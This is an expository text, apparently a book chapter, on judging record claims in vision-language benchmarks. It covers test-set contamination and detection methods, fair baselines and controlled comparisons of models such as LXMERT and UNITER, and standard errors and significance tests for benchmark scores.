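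Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?*, used a design that separates the two effects. They studied programs that learn to score captions from human ratings. One training set contained 68.4% of the samples in another collection's test set, usually with identical ratings. They trained each program with and without the duplicates, then compared the two versions on different parts of the same test:

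effect of memorisation = (gain on duplicated items) − (gain on items with unseen pictures).

The gain is the score of the version trained on everything minus the score of the version trained without the duplicates. If the gain is three points on the leaked items and one point on the rest, about two of the three points come from memorisation. One program, Pearl, gained only on the leaked items, and its gain grew with each pass through the training data. The gain for another program, DENEB, stayed below one point. The share of leaked items alone therefore does not determine how much a score is inflated.

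### Near copies from the web

Web-scale training made overlap harder to avoid. *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017) reports that JFT-300M, a set of 300 million images, contained near copies of 1,648 of about 8,000 COCO validation images. Removing them from the test barely changed the results. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) describes a similar check on image classification tests, with the same outcome.

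These findings are reassuring about pictures that leak without their test answers, but they come from tests of recognising and locating objects. Training sets for vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and produce text, often contain questions and answers in the same format as the tests. In *FineVision*, Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues (2025) searched four open training sets for near copies of pictures from 66 benchmarks. They found matches for between 2.15% and 3.05% of the images in the three older sets, and for 1.02% in their own set, also called FineVision. When they retrained a small model without the matching images, its average score fell by 2.7 to 3.7 points for the older sets and by 1.6 for FineVision.

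Some of that fall may again come from losing useful training data, since the experiment did not compare leaked and unleaked test items. The experiment does show that contamination did not produce FineVision's lead, which was at least 5.1 points before the cleaning and grew afterwards.

The overlap can be far larger in a small field. *ViCLIP-OT* (2026) reports that 401 of the 558 test images in KTVIC, a Vietnamese captioning dataset, were near copies of training images in another Vietnamese dataset. Removing them left 157 test images.

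### The MM-Detect study

Outsiders can search for copies of test items only if they have the training data, and many companies keep theirs secret. Song and colleagues therefore designed MM-Detect, which looks for signs of memorisation in a model's answers. It changes a test item in a way that should not matter to a model that understands it, and checks whether the score falls.

For multiple-choice questions, MM-Detect shuffles the options so that the correct answer moves to a new position. A model that memorised the original order may then choose wrongly. For captions, the procedure has more steps:

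1. Translate the caption into Chinese and back into English, which changes the wording but keeps most of the meaning.
2. Pick a noun, verb or adjective at random in each version and hide it.
3. Show the model the picture with each version and ask for the missing word.
4. Subtract the percentage of correct guesses on the original captions from the percentage on the reworded ones.

A clearly negative result suggests that the model had learned the original wording. Song and colleagues also report how many items a model got right before the change and wrong after it.

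The researchers first tried the method on models they had contaminated on purpose. NoCaps is a captioning benchmark that tests models on objects missing from COCO's captions. A model that had not been trained on 1,000 items from the NoCaps validation set lost 0.9 points when the captions were reworded, while three models that had been trained on them lost between 3.4 and 6.1. So the method can detect a leak, but even a clean model's score falls slightly.

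They then tested nine open models and three closed ones on five datasets: ScienceQA and MMStar for multiple choice, and COCO, NoCaps and Vintage for captions. For each caption dataset they used 1,000 items. The results for seven of the models were:

| Model | COCO, original | COCO, reworded | Change on COCO | Change on NoCaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.1 | 54.4 | −3.7 | +0.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.7 | 51.0 | −2.7 | +0.7 |
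| DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | 23.8 | 21.4 | −2.4 | −1.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 57.5 | 55.3 | −2.2 | +0.8 |
| idefics2-8b | 43.5 | 42.3 | −1.2 | −5.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 34.6 | 34.0 | −0.6 | −2.4 |
| Phi-3-vision | 38.8 | 39.3 | +0.5 | −3.6 |

Song and colleagues conclude that contamination is common in both open and closed models, and that training sets leak more than test sets. The second conclusion rests on ScienceQA, the only dataset for which they tested both. Shuffling lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by 5.3 points on ScienceQA's training questions and 2.4 on its test questions. Eight of the twelve models lost more on the training questions, but most of the differences were small. Teams are allowed to train on training sets, so a leak there matters mainly when someone compares a model that saw the dataset with one that didn't.

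The COCO figures are weaker evidence of contamination than they look. GPT-4o got 231 captions right only before the rewording and about 194 right only after it. If each of those 425 changes were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a net loss of 37 or more would still occur about 4% of the time. Among twelve uncontaminated models, the chance of at least one such drop would be more than one in three.

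Song and colleagues also trained one model with COCO's training captions and one without, then tested both on the validation captions. Rewording the validation captions lowered the first model's score by 3.2 points and the second's by 0.6. A drop like GPT-4o's can therefore come from permitted training on COCO-style captions, even if no test items leaked.

Song and colleagues included Vintage as a recent dataset that should have leaked less, yet it had the two largest drops of any caption dataset, 5.7 points for Phi-3-vision and 5.3 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Either Vintage had leaked badly despite being new, or rewording its captions made the task harder.

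### What detection tests can miss

A model's score can fall on changed items for reasons other than memorisation. A translated caption may be clumsy, and MM-Detect may hide a harder word in it than in the original. An edited picture may contain odd details. The tests can also miss contamination. As Song and colleagues acknowledge, a contaminated model may be good enough to answer the changed items anyway, and a developer who shuffles options during training can defeat the shuffling test.

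Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, deliberately contaminated open models and ran existing detectors on them. The detectors often missed contaminated models or gave weaker signals as contamination increased. Park and colleagues also rate Song and colleagues' approach unreliable, but they describe it as masking images, so it is unclear whether they tried the caption test.

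Their own method changes the picture so that a different answer becomes correct. If a question asks for the speed limit and the sign shows 35, an image generator produces a similar scene in which the sign shows 45. People then discard any picture that does not clearly support one answer. This left 440 of the 765 questions in RealWorldQA, a benchmark of everyday scenes. A model that can read the sign should do about as well as before, while one that memorised "35" should fail. The results for the open model LLaVA-v1.5-7B were:

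| Training | Original pictures | Edited pictures |
|---|---|---|
| No test items | 52.05 | 56.36 |
| One pass through the test | 62.73 | 51.36 |
| Three passes through the test | 79.55 | 44.77 |
| Test items mixed into 665,000 others, one pass | 51.82 | 50.00 |

The method clearly identifies the models that trained on the test alone. The model in the last row is closer to a case of accidental leakage, and contamination did not raise its score at all. The method flagged this model because it counts any fall as a sign of contamination, but this fall was only eight questions out of 440. The clean model gained 4.31 points, which makes the result more convincing, but an outsider testing a closed model has no clean version for comparison.

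The method also works only on questions that require the picture, and it is less sensitive when answers are free text. In a captioning version of the test, three of twelve contaminated models showed no drop, which is a serious limitation for checking COCO captioning records.

Running a contamination detector on a model that cannot have seen the test helps reveal false alarms. In *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026) tested four detectors this way on BLIP-2, an older model with no medical training. Two of the detectors, which look for answers that a model predicts suspiciously easily, flagged BLIP-2 too, so Xu and colleagues advise against using them alone. A third checks whether a model assigns a dataset a higher probability in its published order than in shuffled orders. On one benchmark, it flagged all five models suspected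 of having seen the data but did not flag BLIP-2, which is fairly good evidence of a leak.

The fourth detector searched for near copies of test pictures among 1.85 million medical figures. It flagged up to 19.8% of the images in one benchmark. Xu and colleagues checked the 20 images flagged under their strict settings. With at most one possible exception, each image and its match showed the same kind of scan from the same angle, but of different patients. Medical pictures often look alike, so an automatic search can wrongly flag them as copies.

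### Private and refreshed test sets

Because detection is so uncertain, it helps to keep test answers private, as the COCO and VQA servers do. Those answers cannot leak through a download of the datasets, but the pictures are public, and a model may have trained on them with other text. On the Karpathy split the captions are public too, so a record score there deserves the most suspicion when the model's training data is undisclosed.

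Keeping a test's answers private makes the test harder for outsiders to check. Song and colleagues had to use validation data for COCO and NoCaps because the test captions were unavailable to them. Outsiders cannot look for wrong answers in a hidden test or search open training data for its captions. If the organisers hide the pictures too, readers must trust the organisers' description of the test. The organisers may still have to send the test items to a company's servers to score its closed model.

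Xu and colleagues describe DyePack, a method that makes leaks easier to detect while leaving the test public. Its users mix specially marked items into a test set before releasing it and later check whether a model responds to the marks. The method cannot help with benchmarks that are already public.

Organisers can also keep replacing the items, as with *MMBench-Live* (2026), a continuously updated benchmark for vision-language models. A model cannot have memorised a question written after its training ended, though it may have seen the picture if that came from the web. But scores from different editions are hard to compare, because even a careful copy of the original procedure may produce harder items, as probably happened with Recht and colleagues' new ImageNet images. Researchers claiming a record on a refreshed benchmark therefore need to name the edition and run the older systems again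 on the new items, which may be impossible if a company has withdrawn a model. Organisers can restore some outside checking by publishing each edition once it no longer counts towards the ranking.

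## Which earlier systems a new one is compared with

The third premise of a record claim is that the new system beat the right rivals. A baseline is an earlier or simpler system that researchers use for comparison. If a team credits a particular feature for its system's results, a fair baseline differs from the new system only in that feature. For example, a team that credits its new way of combining words and pictures needs a baseline that combines them in an older way but is otherwise identical. A team that claims only to have the highest-scoring system doesn't need such a baseline, but it does need to include the strongest rivals in its comparison.

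Papers often make both claims from a single table of scores, although the systems in it usually differ in several ways at once.

### What has to match

Before crediting a gap in scores to a new method, a reader should check that the systems had the same:

- training data, including data from other tasks and any part of the validation split
- model size
- picture resolution and visual features (the numbers with which an image network represents a picture)
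- tuning effort
- final training objective, since training a captioning system on CIDEr raises its CIDEr score
- number of models, so that an ensemble does not compete with a single network.

A difference in model size can change a score by as much as a typical record margin. *Achieving Human Parity on Visual Question Answering* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) lists the VQA v2 test-standard scores of many single models. UNIMO scored 74.02 with 110 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and 75.27 with 345 million. UNITER scored 72.91 in its smaller version and 74.02 in its larger one. A team that compared its large model with a rival's small one would start about a point ahead.

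Yan and colleagues also trained their own 110-million-parameter network on different kinds of visual features. It scored 76.50 on test-dev with features that an image network computed for a grid of cells, and 71.61 with features from a network that divides the picture into square patches. They think the patch features carried less information about the objects, and that the patch version needed more training data. But the patch version also used pictures shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, whereas the grid version's pictures had a shorter side of 600 pixels, so the experiment can't separate these possible causes.

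Tuning effort is the hardest condition to check, because papers rarely describe how long a team spent tuning its rivals' systems. In *Show, Ask, Attend, and Answer*, Kazemi and Elqursh (2017) set a record of 64.6 on the first VQA dataset with a fairly small and simple network, 0.4 points above the previous best. They note that other researchers had reported much lower scores with very similar models. A baseline's low score may therefore reflect how someone built and trained it more than what the design can do.

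### LXMERT's two scores

LXMERT, a 2019 model, learns from pictures paired with sentences before it learns to answer the benchmark's questions. Yan and colleagues list its test-standard score as 74.34 in their table of leaderboard entries and 72.54 in their table of single models. The difference almost certainly comes from ensembling, because the LXMERT team combined several models for its entry in the 2019 VQA challenge, while Tan and Bansal (2019) report single-model results in *LXMERT*.

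Tan and Bansal claimed a lead of 2.1 points for their system, LXMERT, over the best published system, which had scored 70.4. If a reader used LXMERT's leaderboard score instead, the lead would appear to be 3.9 points.

The choice of score can decide which system ranks higher. MCAN, a competing system from the same year, also has several test-standard scores. OpenCodePapers, a site that compiles results from papers, lists it at 70.9. Tan and Bansal mention 72.8 for a version with stronger visual features, and Yan and colleagues give 75.23 for its leaderboard entry.

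| Scores compared | LXMERT | MCAN | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT single model, MCAN as in its paper | 72.54 | 70.9 | LXMERT by 1.6 |
| LXMERT single model, MCAN with stronger features | 72.54 | 72.8 | MCAN by 0.3 |
| Leaderboard entries | 74.34 | 75.23 | MCAN by 0.9 |
| LXMERT leaderboard entry, MCAN as in its paper | 74.34 | 70.9 | LXMERT by 3.4 |
| LXMERT single model, MCAN leaderboard entry | 72.54 | 75.23 | MCAN by 2.7 |

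The comparisons in the last two rows are plainly unfair, but easy to produce by copying figures from different tables. Tan and Bansal disclosed the 72.8 in a footnote. They explained that their record claim held on 21 May 2019, their submission deadline, and that the MCAN results came later. Their main table compares LXMERT with published methods, although VQA (2019) also asked for a comparison with the earlier leaderboards.

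LXMERT also had a large advantage in training data. In a first stage, called pretraining, it learned from 9.18 million pairs of pictures and sentences from five datasets, which included VQA v2's own training and validation questions. Tan and Bansal then trained it further on one benchmark, a step called fine-tuning. In their own experiments, the full model scored 69.9 on validation questions, the same network without pretraining scored 65.1, and an older attention network scored 63.1. The new network design therefore added about two points, and pretraining added almost five.

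In one experiment, Tan and Bansal looked at data more directly by changing when LXMERT was trained on extra questions. Other teams had also used extra question-answering datasets, but they added the questions to the final training set. When Tan and Bansal did this with LXMERT, after pretraining it without any question answering, it scored 68.0. It scored 69.9 with a similar amount of data when the questions were used in pretraining instead. This is a fair test of the narrow claim that the extra questions help more in pretraining than in final training.

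### Five models under the same conditions

By 2020 there were many models like LXMERT, all based on BERT, a language model from Google. Single-stream models process words and picture regions together from the start, while dual-stream models process them separately before combining them. Papers disagreed about which design was better. The ViLBERT paper reported that its dual-stream model beat a single-stream baseline, while the UNITER paper reported that its single-stream model beat ViLBERT. But the models had been trained with different settings and on different datasets, of between 3 and 10 million image-text pairs.

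Bugliarello, Cotterell and colleagues (2020), in *Multimodal Pretraining Unmasked*, tested these claims under common conditions. They began by showing that the two designs are closely related. In a BERT-style network, each word or region takes in information from the others according to a table of attention scores. With L for language and V for vision, the table has four blocks:

| | Words | Regions |
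|---|---|---|
| **Words** | S_LL | S_LV |
| **Regions** | S_VL | S_VV |

S_LV, for instance, determines how much each word draws on each region. A single-stream layer uses all four blocks at once, while a dual-stream model has some layers that use only S_LL and S_VV and others that use only S_LV and S_VL. Dual-stream attention is a restricted form of single-stream attention. Bugliarello and colleagues could therefore build both kinds of model in one program by switching blocks on and off, so that differences in code could not affect the results.

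Bugliarello and colleagues first used the official code for ViLBERT, LXMERT and VL-BERT to pretrain all three models on the same 2.77 million captioned web pictures, after removing pictures that appear in the test sets of common benchmarks. The gaps between the models narrowed, and LXMERT lost its clear lead on visual question answering. They think that lead had come from LXMERT's large stock of closely related training data and from practising question answering during pretraining. They also found that the original teams had trained on different shares of VQA v2's validation split. They used only the official training split, which lowered every model's score.

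Next they also held the settings constant, and added VisualBERT and UNITER. All five models had the same visual features from 36 regions per picture, the same pretraining tasks, ten passes through the pretraining data and the same fine-tuning procedure. The published scores below are the ones Yan and colleagues list for the smaller versions of the models, except VisualBERT's, which comes from OpenCodePapers.

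| Model | Design | Published score | Score under common conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNITER | single-stream | 72.70 | 68.8 |
| ViLBERT | dual-stream | 70.55 | 68.7 |
| VL-BERT | single-stream | 71.16 | 68.3 |
| VisualBERT | single-stream | 71 (test-standard) | 68.2 |
| LXMERT | dual-stream | 72.42 | 67.1 |

UNITER, ViLBERT and VL-BERT were up to 2.2 points apart in published results but only 0.5 apart under the same conditions. LXMERT fell from second place to last. All the figures are for test-dev except VisualBERT's published score.

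LXMERT's fall does not show that its design is worse. Tan and Bansal originally trained it for twenty passes through the data. Bugliarello and colleagues allowed ten, and suggest that it needs more. They also started every model from BERT's parameters, whereas Tan and Bansal had found that LXMERT did better starting from random ones, at least with their larger and more closely related data. Identical settings may therefore favour some designs over others. The alternative is to tune each model separately with equal effort, but this takes more work and makes "equal" harder to define.

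#### The repeated runs

Bugliarello and colleagues then measured how much the scores depended on seeds. They pretrained each model ten times with different seeds and fine-tuned each pretrained version once on each of four tasks. The tasks were VQA v2, RefCOCO+ (finding the object that a phrase describes), NLVR2 (judging whether a sentence is true of a pair of photographs) and Flickr30k (matching pictures with captions). The seed alone could change every model's score by more than a point on several tasks. The LXMERT run in the table was the worst of its ten, and on one of the Flickr30k measures it was ten points below LXMERT's average.

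They also took one pretrained copy of each model and fine-tuned it ten times on RefCOCO+ and NLVR2. The standard deviation averaged 0.3 points, but a model's best and worst runs often differed by a point or more. They did not repeat this on VQA v2, so the study's only evidence about seeds on that benchmark comes from the pretraining runs. They concluded that researchers should not base state-of-the-art claims on single runs, and recommended reporting the variation between fine-tuning runs alongside the best result.

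Bugliarello and colleagues also used the ten pretraining runs to test statistically whether the two designs perform differently. They compared ViLBERT with the three single-stream models, leaving out LXMERT because it had done so poorly in their setup. They used a strict threshold (p < 0.005, tightened further because they ran several tests) and found a significant difference on only one of five measures, matching captions to pictures on Flickr30k. They therefore describe the two designs as on a par.

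That conclusion depends partly on the threshold. For VQA v2 the p-value was 0.0017, so a difference this large would be quite unlikely if the two groups had the same average. At the more common threshold of 0.05, with the same kind of correction for five tests, four of the five differences would have been significant. ViLBERT was also the only dual-stream model, so the test can't separate a property of the design from a property of that one model.

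The differences between the individual models were significant on all five measures. UNITER, for example, was reliably better than the others on RefCOCO+. In this setup, UNITER, VL-BERT and VisualBERT differ only in the embedding layer, which encodes words and regions before the main network processes them. The UNITER paper had presented the model's pretraining tasks as its main contribution, but here the other models were pretrained on the same tasks. VisualBERT's embedding layer leaves out the location of each region, which probably explains its low score on finding objects.

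#### The contrast set and the study's limits

The last comparison used a contrast set, which consists of test items changed slightly so that the correct answer is different. On the NLVR2 contrast set, LXMERT lost around 15 points, and models that had been well ahead of it on the ordinary test scored no higher than LXMERT. Bugliarello and colleagues conclude that those models had exploited systematic gaps in the data, and that all five models would perform similarly on data unlike their training data.

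The evidence doesn't fully support the second conclusion. After losing 15 points, LXMERT scores in the mid-fifties on a test where guessing scores about 50. Models that all perform close to guessing will have similar scores, however much they differ on easier material. The contrast set also covers only one of the tasks.

Bugliarello and colleagues list other limits of their study. They tested only the smaller versions of the models, used one pretraining dataset, and did not train the image network further. They tried only a few settings and did not compare the pretraining tasks with one another. Such studies are rare partly because they are expensive. They estimate that pretraining one model ten times and testing it on four tasks would cost about $6,000 on rented machines, and their experiments took 1,500 GPU-days in all.

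### Simple systems that kept up

A controlled study compares elaborate systems with each other. Researchers can also train a very simple system with the same care. If it scores almost as well, the extra parts of the elaborate systems contribute little to their scores.

Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2015), in *Simple Baseline for Visual Question Answering*, did this soon after the first VQA dataset appeared. Their system represents a question as a bag of words, which records the words but not their order. It joins this to features from an image network and picks the most probable answer from a fixed list. They write that the model takes no more than ten lines of code, and it trained in about ten hours on one graphics card. On test-standard, it came close to much more complex networks:

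| System | Yes/no | Number | Other | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM network from the VQA paper | not given | not given | not given | 54.06 |
| NMN+LSTM | not given | not given | not given | 55.10 |
| Bag of words | 76.76 | 34.98 | 42.62 | 55.89 |
| ACK | 79.05 | 36.10 | 40.61 | 55.98 |
| DPPnet | 80.28 | 36.92 | 42.24 | 57.36 |

The best network beat the bag-of-words model by 1.5 points overall because it did better on yes/no and number questions. The bag-of-words model was slightly ahead on all other questions.

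The VQA dataset's creators tested a bag-of-words baseline that scored 52.64 on test-dev, below the 53.74 of their LSTM, a network that reads the words in order. Zhou and colleagues later scored 55.72 on the same split with their own bag-of-words version. They tuned the number of training passes, gave the word layer a much higher learning rate than the answer layer, and adjusted the cut-offs for rare words and answers. Their choice of image network may have helped too. The earlier comparison made word order look more valuable than it was because the bag-of-words baseline was weak.

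Jabri, Joulin and van der Maaten (2016), in *Revisiting Visual Question Answering Baselines*, reported a similar result for multiple-choice questions. Most systems picked an answer from a fixed list of common ones. Their system took a picture, a question and one of the offered answers, and estimated whether the three belonged together. It averaged the word vectors (lists of numbers that represent words) and had no attention or memory mechanism. On Visual7W, a benchmark with four options per question, it scored 67.1, compared with 62.2 for the previous best system.

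A newer image network does not seem to explain that lead, since the system still scored 63.5 with AlexNet, which dates from 2012. How the system handled answers mattered more. On the VQA dataset's multiple-choice task, the same kind of network scored 61.1 on test-dev when it chose from a list of 5,000 answers and 64.9 when it evaluated each offered answer.

The system did not win on that task. It scored 65.2 on test-standard, while the single models that Jabri and colleagues list ranged from 62.4 to 69.9. The model that scored 69.9 used both attention and extra training data from Visual Genome, so its lead doesn't show which of the two helped. An overall score, even a record one, can also hide a weakness on one type of question. The simple system scored only 17.6 on number questions, against 33.5 or more for the rivals whose results they break down by type.

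#### Copied captions

Captioning systems faced an even simpler rival. Devlin, Gupta and colleagues (2015), in *Exploring Nearest Neighbor Approaches for Image Captioning*, built a system that writes nothing new. It works in four steps:

1. Find the training pictures most similar to the test picture, typically between 50 and 200 of them.
2. Collect their captions, five for each picture.
3. Score each caption by its average similarity to the others, leaving out the outliers.
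4. Output the caption with the highest score.

On the COCO server, with five reference captions, the copied captions had a CIDEr score of 88.6, second among the eight automatic systems that Devlin and colleagues list. The top system scored 91.2. With forty references, the copied captions scored 91.6 and that same system scored 92.5. Up to 80% of the captions from one of the lower-ranked systems had already been found to be identical to training captions, so some of its output was in effect copied as well.

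Earlier papers had included a weak baseline that copied a random caption from the single most similar picture. *Language Models for Image Captioning* (2015) repeated that experiment and got a BLEU score of 11.2. Using many neighbours raised the score to 22.3, and using image features tuned for captioning raised it to 26.0, slightly above the 25.7 of the leading caption generator on the same pictures. A new system could therefore beat a "nearest neighbour" baseline by a wide margin or not at all, depending on which version it was compared with.

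But people judged about 27% of the copying system's captions to be at least as good as human ones, compared with 34% for the leading generator. The generator also did better on pictures unlike those in the training set. The copying system had matched the generator's score even though its captions were worse, which is partly a fault of the scoring. Other researchers still found the method useful. *Deep Captioning with Multimodal Recurrent Neural Networks (m-RNN)* (2014) describes a system that writes ten captions of its own and then uses the captions of similar pictures to choose among them.

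### Regions and grids

The 2018 attention system made object regions the standard visual features for both tasks. Regions had outscored a grid by about eight and nine CIDEr points, but that comparison changed the training data as well as the shape of the features. The grid features came from a network trained to classify ImageNet pictures, while the region features came from a detector that had also been trained on Visual Genome's detailed labels.

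Jiang, Misra and colleagues (2020), in *In Defense of Grid Features for Visual Question Answering*, separated the two. They kept the question-answering model the same and took grid features from the same layer of the same detector that supplied the regions. On held-out VQA v2 validation questions the results were:

| Visual features | Additional training on Visual Genome | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
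| Grid | no | 60.76 |
| Grid, same detector as the regions | yes | 63.64 |
| Grid, adjusted detector | yes | 64.37 |
| Regions | yes | 64.29 |

Region features scored 3.5 points higher than ordinary grid features. Training on Visual Genome closed 2.9 points of that gap, and changing the detector to fit each region's information into a single list of numbers during training closed the rest. This change made the detector worse at finding objects but made its grid features better for answering questions, so good object detection was not the most important factor in the model's performance.

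Jiang and colleagues also checked whether the grid scored higher because it gave the model more features, 608 sets per image against 100 for the usual region method. On test-dev, 100 regions scored 66.13, 608 regions scored 66.22 and the grid scored 66.27, so the three were effectively tied. The grid version took 0.02 seconds per image and the region version took 0.89. Jiang and colleagues attribute the success of region features mainly to the Visual Genome labels and to high image resolution.

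Jiang and colleagues then claimed a record of their own, 72.71 on test-standard, using a larger image network and MCAN's method of combining words and pictures. This claim also depends on which systems it is compared with. OpenCodePapers lists 73.4 for the large version of UNITER, whose paper appeared four months earlier, in September 2019. UNITER was pretrained on paired pictures and text and Jiang and colleagues' system was not, so the record probably holds only among systems without such pretraining. Comparing only those systems is reasonable, but the abstract doesn't mention this limit.

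The same paper appears with higher scores in later tables. OpenCodePapers lists it at both 72.71 and 74.16, and Yan and colleagues cite it for a leaderboard entry that combined grid features with another method and scored 76.29. A team that wants to beat "grid features" can choose among three scores that span 3.6 points.

### Comparison tables from companies

When a company publishes a table comparing vision-language models, outsiders usually can't check most of the conditions listed above, because rival companies keep their training data and model sizes secret. Such a table compares whole products, and its fairness depends mainly on which rival models it includes and how they were run.

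In a table of single models by Yan and colleagues at Alibaba, their own best model leads with 77.61, but the table omits Google's SimVLM. In their leaderboard table, SimVLM scores 80.34, just below their own entry of 81.26, whose core was an ensemble of 46 models. SimVLM seems to have been a single model, since OpenCodePapers marks several other entries as ensembles but not this one. They may have had a good reason to omit it, because the single-model table sorts models into two sizes and SimVLM may have fitted neither. Still, a reader who looked only at that table would think that Alibaba had the best single model.

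Comparisons between current models also depend on the test conditions. If one model can run code to crop and enlarge a picture and another cannot, the gap between their scores is partly due to the tool. Differences in reasoning effort, the amount of working a model may produce before it answers, also contribute to the gap. The wording of the prompt can matter just as much. Under VQA's scoring rule, a model that answers "white wall" gets no credit if all ten annotators said "white", so a model asked for a one-word answer has an advantage over one that was not.

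A company usually fills in its rivals' rows either by copying figures from their announcements or by running their models itself. Copied figures show each model at its developer's preferred settings, but those settings differ. A company that runs the models itself can use the same prompts and tools for all of them, but it has little reason to look for the settings that suit a competitor. An independent tester has no product to favour, though a common prompt may still suit one model better than another, much as common training settings seem to have held LXMERT back. A table is easiest to trust when it gives the source and settings for each figure, and when an independent run under one set of conditions produces a similar gap between the models.

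### The case for comparing whole systems

A team could reply that its record belongs to the whole system, including the data, tuning and ensemble. Someone choosing a system wants the best answers and may not care which part of it produces them. A record also shows that a score is attainable, which a controlled study of small models can't do. Gathering better training data is itself an achievement, and the results of Bugliarello and colleagues suggest that it is often the main one.

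This is a good defence of the claim that a system scored highest, provided that the table includes the strongest competing systems. It helps a user only if that same system is available at a price and speed the user can accept. It does not support the claim that a particular new method produced the lead.

After 2018, most leading VQA systems adopted region features. Jiang and colleagues report that these were so slow to compute that most teams extracted them once and stored them, which prevented the teams from training the image network on the questions. If the gains credited to region features came from Visual Genome's labels and higher-resolution images, researchers accepted those limits for almost no benefit in accuracy.

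## Chance differences between runs and the best of many tries

On VQA test-standard, one version of MCAN scored 72.8 and a single LXMERT model scored 72.54. The order might have been different if the two teams had retrained their networks or if the test had used other questions. The fourth premise of a record claim is that the margin is too large for chance or repeated attempts to explain.

Chance affects a score in three ways. The training seed sets a network's starting values and the order of its training examples, so two runs of the same program with different seeds produce slightly different models. Many vision-language models also generate words partly at random, so the same trained model may give different answers to the same question. Finally, the test contains a limited number of items, and a different sample of similar items would have suited some systems better.

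Chance differences between training runs matter for the claim that a method works better, because that claim covers every model the method might produce. They matter much less for the claim that a particular finished model is the best, because users get that same model even if its training run was lucky. The choice of test questions matters for both claims, unless the claim is only that a system scored highest on those exact questions. Readers usually want to know about similar questions too, so *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the test questions as a random sample from an unlimited pool.

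### The standard error on VQA test-standard

The standard error is the typical distance between a score on n randomly drawn questions and the average over the whole stock. If the questions are independent,

standard error = (standard deviation of the scores on single questions) / √n.

The true average lies within 1.96 standard errors of the score about 95% of the time.

VQA's download page lists 447,793 test questions for VQA v2, slightly fewer than the 453,000 in the paper that introduced the dataset. *Multi-modality Latent Interaction Network for Visual Question Answering* (2019) reports that test-dev contains a quarter of the test questions. If the test set's four splits are about equal, test-standard has roughly 112,000 questions, and a few thousand more or fewer would hardly change the result.

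Each question is scored from 0 to 1. If the average score is 0.7, the standard deviation is at most √(0.7 × 0.3) = 0.46, and it reaches that maximum only if every answer gets either full marks or nothing. Partial credit lowers it, so 0.4 is a reasonable working value. The standard error of the average over 112,000 questions is then 0.4/√112,000 = 0.0012, or 0.12 percentage points, and the 95% margin is about ±0.23 points.

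This is slightly too optimistic because the questions are not independent. The test set has 81,434 images, so each has about 5.5 questions. A system that misreads a dark or cluttered picture will probably get several of its questions wrong. Miller's correction adds a term for every pair of questions about the same image:

clustered standard error = √[SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)].

Here SE is the uncorrected standard error, sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two questions about one image, s̄ is the overall average, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. If every image has m questions whose scores have a correlation of ρ, the formula simplifies to SE × √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). With m = 5.5 and a correlation of 0.1, the standard error rises from 0.12 to 0.14 points. Even if a system scored the same on every question about an image, the standard error would be only 0.28 points.

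The correction can be much larger on other tests. Miller measured it for Anthropic's models on three language benchmarks. The correction multiplied the standard error by 1.10 on RACE-H, a reading test with about three questions per passage, and by 3.05 on DROP, which has about sixteen.

### Comparing two systems on the same questions

If two systems had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be √(SE_A² + SE_B²), or 0.17 points for two systems at 0.12. On a benchmark they answer the same questions, and a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. Some of the luck therefore cancels out:

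paired standard error = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B),

where r is the correlation between the two systems' scores across questions. With r = 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.12 points, so a lead of more than about 0.23 would be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. MCAN's lead of 0.26 just passes. If the correction for shared images raises the standard error to 0.14, the threshold becomes 0.28 and the same lead fails.

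Leads of a point or more on test-standard are too large for this kind of chance to explain. Settling closer cases requires each system's score on every question, which only the organisers have. The organisers could publish paired comparisons without revealing any answers.

A lead of a few points on a small test may be due to chance. Miller invents two models, Galleon and Dreadnought, to show how a table of scores can mislead. Dreadnought leads by 3.1 points on HumanEval, a programming test, and by 2.7 on MGSM, a set of mathematics problems in several languages. Galleon leads by 2.5 on MATH. Only Galleon's lead, the smallest of the three, is statistically significant, because MATH has 5,000 independent problems. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the 95% interval for the difference runs from 7.2 points in Dreadnought's favour to 1.0 in Galleon's. The MGSM interval also includes zero.

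### Why 5,000 captioned images give a noisier result

The Karpathy test split has 5,000 images, while VQA test-standard has 112,000 questions. If individual scores varied as much on both, the standard error on the Karpathy split would be √(112,000/5,000) = 4.7 times as large. CIDEr scores vary more than VQA scores, since a caption that shares rare phrases with the references can score far above 100. But each system writes only one caption per image, so the standard error needs no correction for clustering.

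Suppose the scores on single images have a standard deviation of 100 CIDEr points. The standard error of the average over 5,000 images is then 100/√5,000 = 1.4 points. The Meshed-Memory Transformer led the best rival ensemble by 2.5 points on this split. If the two systems' scores had a correlation of 0.5 across images, that lead would be 1.8 standard errors, slightly too small to be significant. With a correlation of 0.8, it would be 2.8 standard errors, which is convincing. Readers can't work out the correlation from the two average scores alone.

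Because the reference captions are public, anyone with both systems' captions can easily use a bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty in the difference between their CIDEr scores. They draw 5,000 images at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and calculate the difference on that sample. After they repeat this several thousand times, the middle 95% of the differences form a 95% confidence interval.

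Using the COCO server's 40,775 test images would reduce the standard error to about a third of its size on the Karpathy split. This applies only to scores computed with five reference captions per image, because only 5,000 of the images have forty reference captions.

### Random variation in a model's answers

The VQA systems of 2017 picked the highest-scoring answer from a list, so a finished model gave the same answers every time. Models that write their answers word by word usually have a setting called temperature, which controls how often they choose a word other than the most probable one. *evalci* (2026) warns that when the temperature allows such choices, two evaluations of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

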